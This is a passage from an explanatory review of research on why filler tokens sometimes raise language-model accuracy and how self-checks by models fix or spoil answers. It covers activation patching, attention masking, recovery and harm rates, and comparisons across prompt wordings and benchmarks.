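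*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) offers a related interpretation of pause tokens. At the start of a text, pauses may act as attention sinks, which absorb attention that would otherwise blend the real tokens' vectors together. At the end, they may give the last real tokens more room to pass on their information. Filler could therefore help for different reasons depending on where it is placed.

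To test their explanation, Shi and colleagues built a module called ARM that imitates the effect of the slashes without filler or training. It finds activations close to zero in the first layer and pushes them away from zero by random amounts.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Slashes | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
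| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

ARM did not lower any reported score when researchers tried it on seven models and six tests of reasoning and coding. Most of the gains were small. On HumanEval they ranged from 1.2 to 3.7 points, or two to six problems out of 164. The largest gain, 13.3 points on AIME 2025, amounts to four problems out of 30. On tests that mostly require knowledge, scores usually moved by less than a point.

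Llama's MATH-500 score without slashes or ARM is 35.4%, 41.8% or 43.0% in different comparisons from the paper. That 7.6-point spread is much larger than the 2.8 points Llama gained from ARM. The gains all go in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but choosing favourable settings could also produce this pattern. ARM has settings for how many activations to change and how close to zero they must be, and accuracy drops when these settings are outside certain ranges.

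Even if the gains are real, they show only that disturbing the first layer can help, and slashes might help for another reason. As the theory predicts, repeating an irrelevant word also worked. Adding 55 copies of "he" raised accuracy, while a random sentence did not. The theory is harder to reconcile with the result for question marks, which are just as repetitive as slashes but lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 72.4% to 69.6%. Slashes at the start of the prompt, where every later token can attend to them, lowered the score by the same amount. Shi and colleagues suggest that slashes there disrupt the system prompt, but they do not know why different symbols have different effects.

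### Filler that cannot attend to the question

A list of animals helped Qwen3-235B count variables in code much more than Fibonacci numbers did. Baherwani and colleagues looked inside the model to try to find where this difference arises.

They used activation patching: they ran the model with animals as filler, saved the residual stream at all the filler positions in one layer, and inserted it into the same layer of a run with Fibonacci numbers as filler. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between the two fillers each patch closed. Values above 100% mean that the patched run did slightly better than the run with animals.

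| Layer patched (of 94) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 30 | 114% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |
| 90 | −6% |

The researchers conclude that the benefit emerges in early layers, though they note that the early vectors may only steer later computation. The decline between layers 30 and 70 is more informative than the high figures at the top of the table. At layer 0 the model has done almost no processing, so the patch nearly replaces the Fibonacci numbers with animal names and should close most of the gap under any explanation. A patch at layer 70 comes too late, probably because the answer position has already received the useful information from the filler. That information could be a computed result or a cue.

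The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty tokens of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit of animals alone, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. Both orders contain the same number of tokens of each kind, so extra room for computation does not explain the difference. The first tokens might instead act as a cue that affects how the model treats the rest.

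The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the correct answer from the average of the filler's vectors. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. At layer 75, the probe was right 70% of the time with animals and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 56% for the version without filler. The filler's vectors therefore contain information about the answer, with more of it for animals than for Fibonacci numbers, but the probe cannot show whether the model uses this information. Copying the filler from another question, as Brauer and colleagues did, would test whether it does.

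The clearest evidence against the idea that a model works on the question while it reads filler comes from multiplication problems given without solved examples. The researchers masked attention so that the filler could not attend to anything before it, while the answer position could still attend to the filler.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
| Counting | 60.9% |
| Counting, with everything earlier masked | 60.7% |

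With the mask, the model had no access to the question at the counting positions, yet it kept nearly all of the gain. The gain must therefore come from something the same count would add to any problem, such as a change in attention, a shift in positions or a cue. With ten solved examples and random numbers as filler, masking only the question also preserved the gain. Accuracy was 63.9% without filler, 67.0% with filler and 67.5% with both filler and the mask.

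These gains are only three or four points on 1,000 problems, and other masks gave mixed results. In a separate set of runs without examples, stopping the numbers in the count from attending to one another reduced accuracy from 50.8% to 48.1%, which suggests that computation at one number may build on computation at others. Qwen3-235B also gains little from filler. A much stronger test would be to mask the question in DeepSeek V3 on the equations, where filler nearly doubled its score.

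### Which explanation fits which result

The best explanation for the gains of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on recalled facts and equations is that the models work on the question while reading the filler. When the researchers copied the donor's dots, the donor's answer became more likely, which neither a general shift nor a cue would explain. The earlier results on the placement and type of filler also fit, except that DeepSeek V3 did worse with scrambled filler, perhaps because an unpredictable sequence interferes with this work.

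The same explanation probably holds for Claude Opus 4.5, but the evidence is indirect. The model's answers clearly improved only when the filler came after the question, and nearly every kind of filler worked. The effect of position is not conclusive, because a cue might also be stronger just before the answer than at the start.

Baherwani and colleagues came closer to testing what Opus 4.5 computes when they told it to reply "N/A" instead of giving the product whenever the product was odd. The model followed this rule for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with a count to 100 as filler, and its accuracy on the remaining problems did not fall. The researchers interpret this as hidden computation about an answer the model has not yet produced. But a product is odd only when both numbers are odd, so the model could check the last digit of each number without multiplying. The filler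 may have helped with that check, or it may just have made the model more likely to apply the rule.

For Qwen3-235B, the same filler raised compliance with this rule from 0% to 98.8%, while accuracy on the other problems fell substantially. This looks more like a change in how the model responds to the prompt than an improvement in its calculation. Solved examples also reverse which kinds of filler help this model with multiplication, which would also fit the filler acting as a cue. The masking results fit either a cue or a general shift. In Qwen3.5-397B, lists of words clearly act as a cue, because they make the model abandon the short answer format.

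The gains from slashes before the question are the hardest to explain. The model cannot work on the question at the slashes, because attention reaches only earlier tokens. The slashes could cause a general shift in the model's processing or act as a cue, and the gains are small enough that part of them may be chance.

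## How a self-check gains and loses correct answers

Unlike filler, a self-check starts from an answer the model has already written. Researchers can therefore score the answers before and after the check and count how many changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. A check usually does some of both, which explains much of the disagreement about self-checks.

### Four ways to run a check

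| Procedure | First call | Later calls | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check in the original prompt | The question plus "double-check your answer" | None | The last answer in the reply |
| Answer, then revise | The question | The question, the first answer and a request to answer again | The new answer |
| Answer, critique, revise | The question | A request to look for problems, then a request to improve the answer | The new answer |
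| Keep or change | The question | The question, the first answer and a request for a verdict, with a correction if needed | The first answer, unless the verdict is "change" |

When the check is part of the original prompt, the model may never write a separate draft. If it doesn't, researchers have no first answer to score and can only compare the result with a run that lacks the instruction. The other procedures save the first answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had the model answer and then revise on logic puzzles and word games. For harder reasoning questions, they added a written critique before the revision to identify specific gaps.

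A keep-or-change check needs a rule for replies that contain no usable verdict, and this rule can determine the result. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the first answer in these cases. OLMo-3-7B, an open model, got 533 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K right both before and after the check. Its verdict was to keep the answer 869 times, and the software kept another 432 answers by default. No answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so we can learn little from the unchanged score about how well the model checked its work.

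### The four outcomes and the formula

After a self-check, a right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong.

A self-check can change many answers while barely changing the overall score. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, Stav and colleagues found that a check moved Claude Haiku 4.5's score only from 35.0% to 34.5%, even though 12.75% of all its answers changed from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. The check corrected about 20% of the answers that were initially wrong (the recovery rate) and spoiled about 38% of those that were initially right (the harm rate).

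The change in accuracy follows from these two rates and the initial accuracy. Suppose a model answers N questions with initial accuracy a. It gets N(1 − a) wrong, and a check with recovery rate r turns N(1 − a)r of those right. It gets Na right, and a check with harm rate h turns Nah of those wrong. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

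The check leaves accuracy unchanged when the harm rate equals r(1 − a)/a. The table applies the formula to a check that corrects 35% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong.

| Initial accuracy | Change in accuracy | Break-even harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +15 points | 35% |
| 75% | +5 points | 11.7% |
| 87.5% | 0 | 5% |
| 90% | −1 point | 3.9% |
| 95% | −3 points | 1.8% |

The same check therefore helps a mediocre model but hurts a good one, because the good model has few errors to fix and many correct answers to lose. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that if a model is 95% accurate, even a check that fixes every error lowers accuracy if it changes more than 1 in 19 correct answers (about 5.3%) to wrong ones.

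The results in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fit this pattern. On GSM8K, a check raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 3.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, but its accuracy still rose because it started with many more errors and fixed 45% of them. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 24% of its errors, which was enough to offset losing only 1.6% of its right answers.

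When initial accuracy is very low, a self-check can raise the score even if it makes most of the right answers wrong. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 went from 13.5% to 20.0% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. The check changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed 17% of its wrong ones. A model that replaced every answer with a random guess among five options would also average 20%, so a rise like this is weak evidence that the model found its mistakes.

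Many papers report only the accuracy before and after a check, which doesn't show how many answers the check fixed and how many it spoiled. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 191 to 183 after a check. Reitich shows that the check must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, and could have fixed anywhere from none to all of the nine wrong ones. In another version, the experimenters used the answer key to let the model revise only its wrong answers. The score rose from 191 to 195, so the check fixed exactly four. Nobody can use this version in practice, because it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

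The formula is exact for questions that researchers have already scored. Using it to predict the effect on another model or task assumes that the two rates carry over, and often they don't. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected 20% in the first round and no more after that. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and slips are easier to fix than a wrong approach to the problem. A strong model may therefore have fewer errors to fix and a lower recovery rate.

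### Repeating the check

If the two rates stay the same from round to round, repeated checks lead to a fixed accuracy that doesn't depend on the starting point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the accuracy after t rounds:

$$A_t = L - (1-r-h)^t\,(L - A_0), \qquad L = \frac{r}{r+h}$$

Here A₀ is the initial accuracy and L is the limit. With a recovery rate of 35% and a harm rate of 5%, the limit is 87.5%, which is the break-even accuracy in the table above. Each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to the limit. Over three rounds, a model that starts at 50% rises to 65%, 74% and then 79%, while one that starts at 95% drops to 92%, 90% and then 89%.

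The researchers estimated the rates from a single round, and the predicted curve closely matched five actual rounds in tests with eight models and eight sets of questions. Later rounds may still drift from the prediction because the easy errors disappear first, which should lower the recovery rate. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rarely kept rising after the first one or two rounds and often moved up and down instead.

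### Twenty-nine open models

Zhang ran one round of revision on 29 open models with up to 123 billion parameters. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (3,270 yes/no questions about short passages), and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Some models have no result on some tests, which leaves 82 model-test combinations.

| Test | Combinations | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose | Moved by less than 1 point |
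|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 16 | 17 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 14 | 10 |

Scores changed by less than a point in more than half of the combinations, but a few changed by far more. Devstral 2, a coding model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, well below chance. It must have reversed most of its answers or stopped giving them in the required form.

On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, but this may not reflect better reasoning. Three other models scored exactly 84.77% before any check, which suggests that they gave the same answer, presumably "no", to every question and that this answer is right about 85% of the time. The revision prompt told models to correct any answer that the premises did not justify, and a model could approach 84.77% just by answering "no" more often.

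For six combinations, Zhang gives the number of questions with each outcome, and the rates below follow from those counts.

| Model | Test | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
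| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 |

Llama-3.1-70B's results on BoolQ nearly match the worked example above. It started near 90% accuracy, corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, which lowered its accuracy by about a point. OLMo-3.1-32B corrected a smaller share of its errors on BoolQ but still gained accuracy, because it rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one.

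### The 25-point gain

Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points, even though it had the same recovery rate as the larger Llama model and a much higher harm rate. This was possible only because it started at 17.4%, which is remarkably low for GSM8K. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 71.0% before any check when Yang and colleagues tested it. Qwen2.5-7B also scored far higher in Yang's study (91.9%) than in Zhang's (21.7%), as did Qwen2.5-72B (95.7% and 40.9%).

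The most likely explanation is that these models could not write out their working in their first answers. This is an inference, because Zhang prints the revision prompts but not the prompt for the first answer. A short token limit could also have cut off the working, but then many answers should have been missing. In the OLMo-3-7B run, which had a limit of 256 tokens, only 18 of 1,319 answers were missing. The models that wrote a reasoning trace first mostly scored between 72% and 95%.

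If so, the check may have helped Llama-3.1-8B mainly by letting it do the working it had skipped. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) describes this effect. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on a set of common-sense questions without writing out its reasoning. A check that made it give reasons before its verdict raised this to 75.92%, the same score as when it wrote out its reasoning the first time. The 0.57-point gain is small enough to be chance, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

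Zhang's keep-or-change prompt for arithmetic doesn't quite fit this explanation. It allows only a verdict and an answer as output, so a model that followed it would have had no room for working in the second call either. Llama-3.1-8B may not have followed it. Of the 18 models that started below 50% on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was also the only one to gain more than 1.3 points.

Whatever caused the gain, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.0% after the self-check, far below what a similar model can score with an ordinary prompt that lets it write out the solution.

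### How the wording shifts the balance

Zhang also compared five wordings of the check on BoolQ, using 11 models and the same first answers for each wording. One wording was neutral, two urged the model to keep its answer, and two urged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it the least. The stronger calls to switch changed more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

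Even the neutral wording favoured keeping the answer, because it included an instruction not to change the answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Zhang gives no margins of error for the averages, and most models lost accuracy on BoolQ anyway, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

Yang and colleagues measured the trade-off in Llama 3 8B with three wordings, averaged over GSM8K, BoolQ and MMLU.

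| Wording | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question again | 29.3% | 9.1% |
| Encourage confidence in the answer | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Ask for errors in the answer | 48.7% | 32.2% |

The wording mostly affected how readily the model changed its answer. When asked to find errors, it corrected more wrong answers but also changed many more right answers to wrong ones. On BoolQ, where its initial accuracy was 62.3%, the rates of these changes imply a net loss of about five percentage points. Llama also changed its answers less often, including the wrong ones, when more of the solved examples showed a model keeping a right answer.

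A better-worded prompt can still prevent harm. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng used a prompt that makes the model verify its answer before revising it. This cut GPT-4o-mini's harm rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The gain was small because preventing harm does not raise the recovery rate.

### Answers that waver

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one of the most common checks, "Are you sure? Think and answer again," in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*. They used the BoolQ questions without their passages, so the models had to answer from memory.

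| Model | Before | After | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 29.0% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 23.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.6% | 62.5% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 67.7% | 58.8% |

Llama's high recovery rate partly reflects the yes/no format, in which any change to a wrong answer makes it right. A model that tossed a coin would have recovery and harm rates of 50% each. A better measure is how much more often a model changes its wrong answers than its right ones, and for Llama the difference was only nine percentage points. In Zhang's test, the same model had the passage to check against and a prompt that discouraged changes, and it lost only one point on BoolQ.

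When the researchers repeated the check for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. A coin toss in each round would produce that many changes less than a fifth of the time. The model therefore tended to reverse its previous answer rather than choose at random, as if each check were an objection.

The group found some support for this inside Llama 3 8B. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, to track how strongly the model favoured the right answer at each layer. The curves after "Are you sure?" and after "You are wrong" were nearly the same. Llama also changed nearly the same share of its right answers to wrong ones, 58.2% after the question and 58.4% after the denial. By contrast, OpenAI's o1-preview did so for 13.2% after the question and 24.3% after the denial, while GPT-4o did so more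 often after the question.

Zhang and colleagues also deleted parts of the conversation to measure how much each contributed to the final answer. When a model overturned a right answer, the request to check usually contributed most, and when it kept the answer, the original question contributed more. They call this prompt bias. But part of the result comes from the method, because deleting the request removes most of the model's reason to change its first answer and so should make the changed answer less likely.

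A simple remedy is to repeat the original question after the request to check. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy after the check from 79.2% to 83.6% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 49.2% to 52.4%, though both stayed below their initial accuracy. Fine-tuning worked better. The group trained GPT-4o on ten examples and Llama on four, each showing a correct answer that stays correct after a check. The harm rate on BoolQ fell to zero, and both models ended slightly above their initial accuracy.

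The group ran these experiments before mid-February 2025. In a few manual trials of a later version of GPT-4o, they saw fewer failures, and the model changed its answers less readily.

### Neutral wording and zero temperature

Liu and colleagues argue that self-checks fail because of how researchers run them. They recommend a prompt that doesn't hint at whether the answer is right or wrong, and a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one.

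Sampling the verdict at zero temperature prevents random reversals, which spoil more answers than they fix if most first answers are right. Suppose a model gives a probability of 80% to the verdict that its answer is correct. It will reach the opposite verdict 20% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 6% of the time at 0.5, and never at zero.

To illustrate biased wording, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 where one can find a snake in tall grass, and it correctly chose "field". When they told it to find problems with its answer, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When they used a neutral request to verify the answer, it kept "field". The table shows accuracy averaged over up to six tests, all at zero temperature.

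| Model | Before the check | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |

The neutral wording removed a loss of 6 to 12 points for three of the four models, which is good evidence that wording caused much of the loss in earlier experiments. But the gain over the first answer is only about one point, and the researchers did not repeat the runs to estimate the random error.

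The reported gains for Qwen2.5 are larger, but they seem to come from fixing poor first answers. The 14-billion-parameter model started at 74.5% on GSM8K, below the 3-billion-parameter version's 85.2%, and rose to 88.6% after the self-check. A larger model in the same family is unlikely to be that much worse at grade-school maths, so something probably went wrong with the first prompt or the scoring.

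The evidence for zero temperature is weaker. Higher temperatures made the check worse for GPT-3.5 but had little effect on GPT-4, which tended to give its reasons before its verdict. Zero temperature is also not enough to prevent harm. Stav and colleagues used it throughout and found gains on every test when they pooled their five models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed 38% of its right answers on the BBEH questions to wrong ones.

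### A learned rule for when to revise

If a check fixes some answers and spoils others, a system could try to predict which answers to check. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, the answer's length and whether it had the right format. The system ran the check only on answers the classifier selected, which also saved computation.

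The rule worked best on BoolQ. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% with the rule. Across the models with a result, the rule beat both never revising and always revising in 19 of 25 cases on BoolQ, 5 of 28 on GSM8K, and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. The typical gain over the first answer was half a point or less on every test.

Some of the rule's apparent successes came from the check itself. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.6% on GSM8K with the rule and 43.0% when it always revised. The rule can also block useful changes. On Corr2Cause, it kept Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1% and prevented the entire 28-point rise from revising. Zhang also tried choosing whether to never revise, always revise or follow the rule for each combination of model and test. The chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations.

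Training such a rule requires questions with known answers, and Zhang did not test whether a rule trained on one task works on another. Zhang also could not confirm for every result that the questions used to tune the rule were separate from those used to test it, so the reported gains may be too high. Reitich tried a simpler approach on GSM8K, grouping problems by visible features such as length and number of sentences. A second model chose between two candidate answers, and the features only weakly predicted where its choice would help.

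## Which tasks benefit from a self-check

In 2023, two research groups reported that models improved their answers by checking them, and a third found that checking made answers worse. The groups mostly tested different tasks, and the gains came largely from writing and recalling facts, while the losses came from reasoning. The groups also made different comparisons, and one of the larger gains disappears when the model gets a better first prompt.

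### Drafting and rewriting

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a model write a draft, then comment on it and rewrite it up to four times. Examples in the prompt showed the model how to identify a specific fault and suggest a fix. For example, if a program adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the model should comment that the loop is slow and suggest the formula N(N + 1)/2. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

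| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a dialogue | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Making code readable | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Making code faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Including up to 30 given words | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 92.9% | 93.1% |

For dialogue, acronyms and sentiment, judges compared the two versions, and each version's figure is the share of comparisons it won. The 49-point gap for dialogue means judges preferred the rewritten reply three times out of four. People judged a subset of the outputs, and GPT-4's preferences correlated with theirs at 68% to 82%, depending on the task.

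These are good results for writing, but they don't show that the first drafts contained mistakes. In its comments, the model rated each reply on qualities such as how engaging it was, and judges may just like livelier replies. Some of the gain may also come from listing those qualities, which a user could do in the first prompt.

The content of the comments mattered. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs on its first attempt and 24.8% when it rewrote them without any comments to work from. General comments about efficiency raised the share to 26.0%, and specific ones raised it to 27.5%.

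On maths, none of the three models gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, even though a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points, so the model could fix some errors that it could not find by itself.

### Checking facts one at a time

A model can check a list or a biography one fact at a time, which is easier than judging a whole solution. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions, and then writes a final version. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York might include Hillary Clinton in its draft. It would then write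 the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answer "Chicago", and leave her out of the final list.

The tests used Llama 65B, an open model, without search or other tools. In one test, the model answered 56 questions of this kind, such as which politicians came from Boston. In another, it wrote short biographies, and an automatic fact-checker estimated the share of correct statements. The biography figures below combine that share with the average number of statements.

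| Average per answer | Correct: before | After | Wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in a list | 0.59 | 0.38 | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| Statements in a biography | 9.3 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.5 |

The share of names that were correct rose from 17% to 36%, but only because the model deleted many wrong ones. It also deleted over a third of the correct names, which makes the self-check a poor choice for a user who wants a complete list. The self-check worked much better on biographies, where it removed half of the wrong statements and very few correct ones. On a third test, of factual questions with several answers, the model gave fewer wrong answers and found more of the right ones.

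The method works because recalling one fact is easier than producing a list that meets a condition. Only 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of its questions about individual names correctly.

Hiding the draft while the model answered these questions also helped. Of the statements in the biographies, 60.8% were correct with the draft visible and 63.7% with it hidden. Adding a step in which the model explicitly compared each answer with the draft raised this to 71.4%. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" worked better than yes/no questions when the draft was hidden. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes/no question contained.

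A self-check can't supply knowledge the model lacks. PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web, remained more accurate on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about specialised fields such as engineering, where a model without outside data may confirm a wrong answer.

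### Losses on reasoning

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-checks on maths and common-sense questions. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

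| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |

With the answer key, the harm rate is zero, so changing answers can only help. On a multiple-choice test, even guessing would look like self-correction. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the questions wrong. If it had picked at random from the options it hadn't yet tried, two rounds would have fixed half of those errors and raised its score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

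Two earlier methods, RCI (recursive criticism and improvement) and Reflexion, which has a model reflect on failed attempts, had shown gains with the help of an answer key. The gains disappeared when Huang and colleagues removed the key.

As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the wording of the check explains some of the losses. The check for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 told the model to find problems with its answer. With a more neutral request to verify the answer, GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question out of 200. But Llama 2 still fell from 64% to 24% on CommonsenseQA after one round with neutral wording. None of the wordings improved on the first answer.

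The group also reran the Self-Refine task in which the model has to write text that includes a set of given words. The original first prompt didn't make it clear that the text had to contain all of them, and this requirement became clear only at the checking stage.

| First prompt | First draft | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% |
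| With an instruction to include all the words | 81.8% | 75.1% |

Adding one sentence to the first prompt improved the text more than the whole self-check procedure did, and it took one model call instead of seven. Once the first prompt was clear, the self-check made the text worse.

Huang and colleagues also compared majority voting with debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with nine responses in a debate and 88.2% with a vote over nine separate answers. They didn't run the same comparison for a single model checking itself, but their other results suggest that voting would score higher there too. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% after one round of self-checking, which took three calls, while a slightly older version scored 82.5% with a vote over three answers.

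### When checking is easier than answering

Kamoi and colleagues conclude from their survey that errors are easier to recognise than to avoid in only some tasks. Models revise well when given reliable feedback, but they usually can't produce such feedback on their own answers. Researchers have reported self-check failures in arithmetic, code generation, planning and questions answered from memory.

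The survey identifies two kinds of task that suit a self-check. In one, the answer splits into parts that the model can check separately, such as the names in a list. In the other, the answer has to meet a condition that is simple to test. In the Game of 24, for example, the player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Finding a combination can take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation.

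A self-check can fail even when the answer is easy to test, though. Looking for missing words in a text is a very simple check, yet it lowered the score in Huang and colleagues' rerun. The survey also lists a failure on graph colouring, where the solver must give connected points different colours. Verifying a colouring only requires checking each connection in turn, but a model has to do this without mistakes and then fix any errors without introducing new ones.

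### Logic puzzles

The clearest gains in newer models come from a task in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Stav and colleagues gave five models 234 satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which the solver sets each variable to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. One example has 19 variables and 40 conditions, such as "x14 or x19 is true". There are 524,288 ways to set the variables, but checking a proposed solution only requires reading 40 short conditions.

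| Model | First answer | After the check | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These results differ in their harm rates. When a self-check confirms all 40 conditions, the model has no reason to change its answer, so even a model that starts at 97% can improve.

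It's less clear how much of the gain required a separate check. The first prompt asked for a solution that satisfied every condition, while the check prompt also told the model to go through the conditions one by one. Stav and colleagues kept new facts about the problem out of the second prompt. But the instruction to test each condition is useful in itself, and the model might have followed it the first time if the first prompt had included it.

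The study also did not compare self-checking with another method that uses the same amount of computation. A simple alternative would be to solve each problem twice and keep a solution that passes. If the two attempts were independent, at least one would be right 94% of the time for Haiku and 57% of the time for Mistral. The real figures would be lower, because two attempts tend to fail on the same hard problems. Haiku's gain is about the most that a second attempt could achieve. Mistral's gain is larger than that, so Mistral probably benefited from repairing its first answer or from the better instructions.

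### Hard reasoning questions

The results were much more mixed on BBEH, the set of hard reasoning tasks, and on Humanity's Last Exam. BBEH has both short-answer and multiple-choice questions.

| Model | BBEH, written | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
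| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
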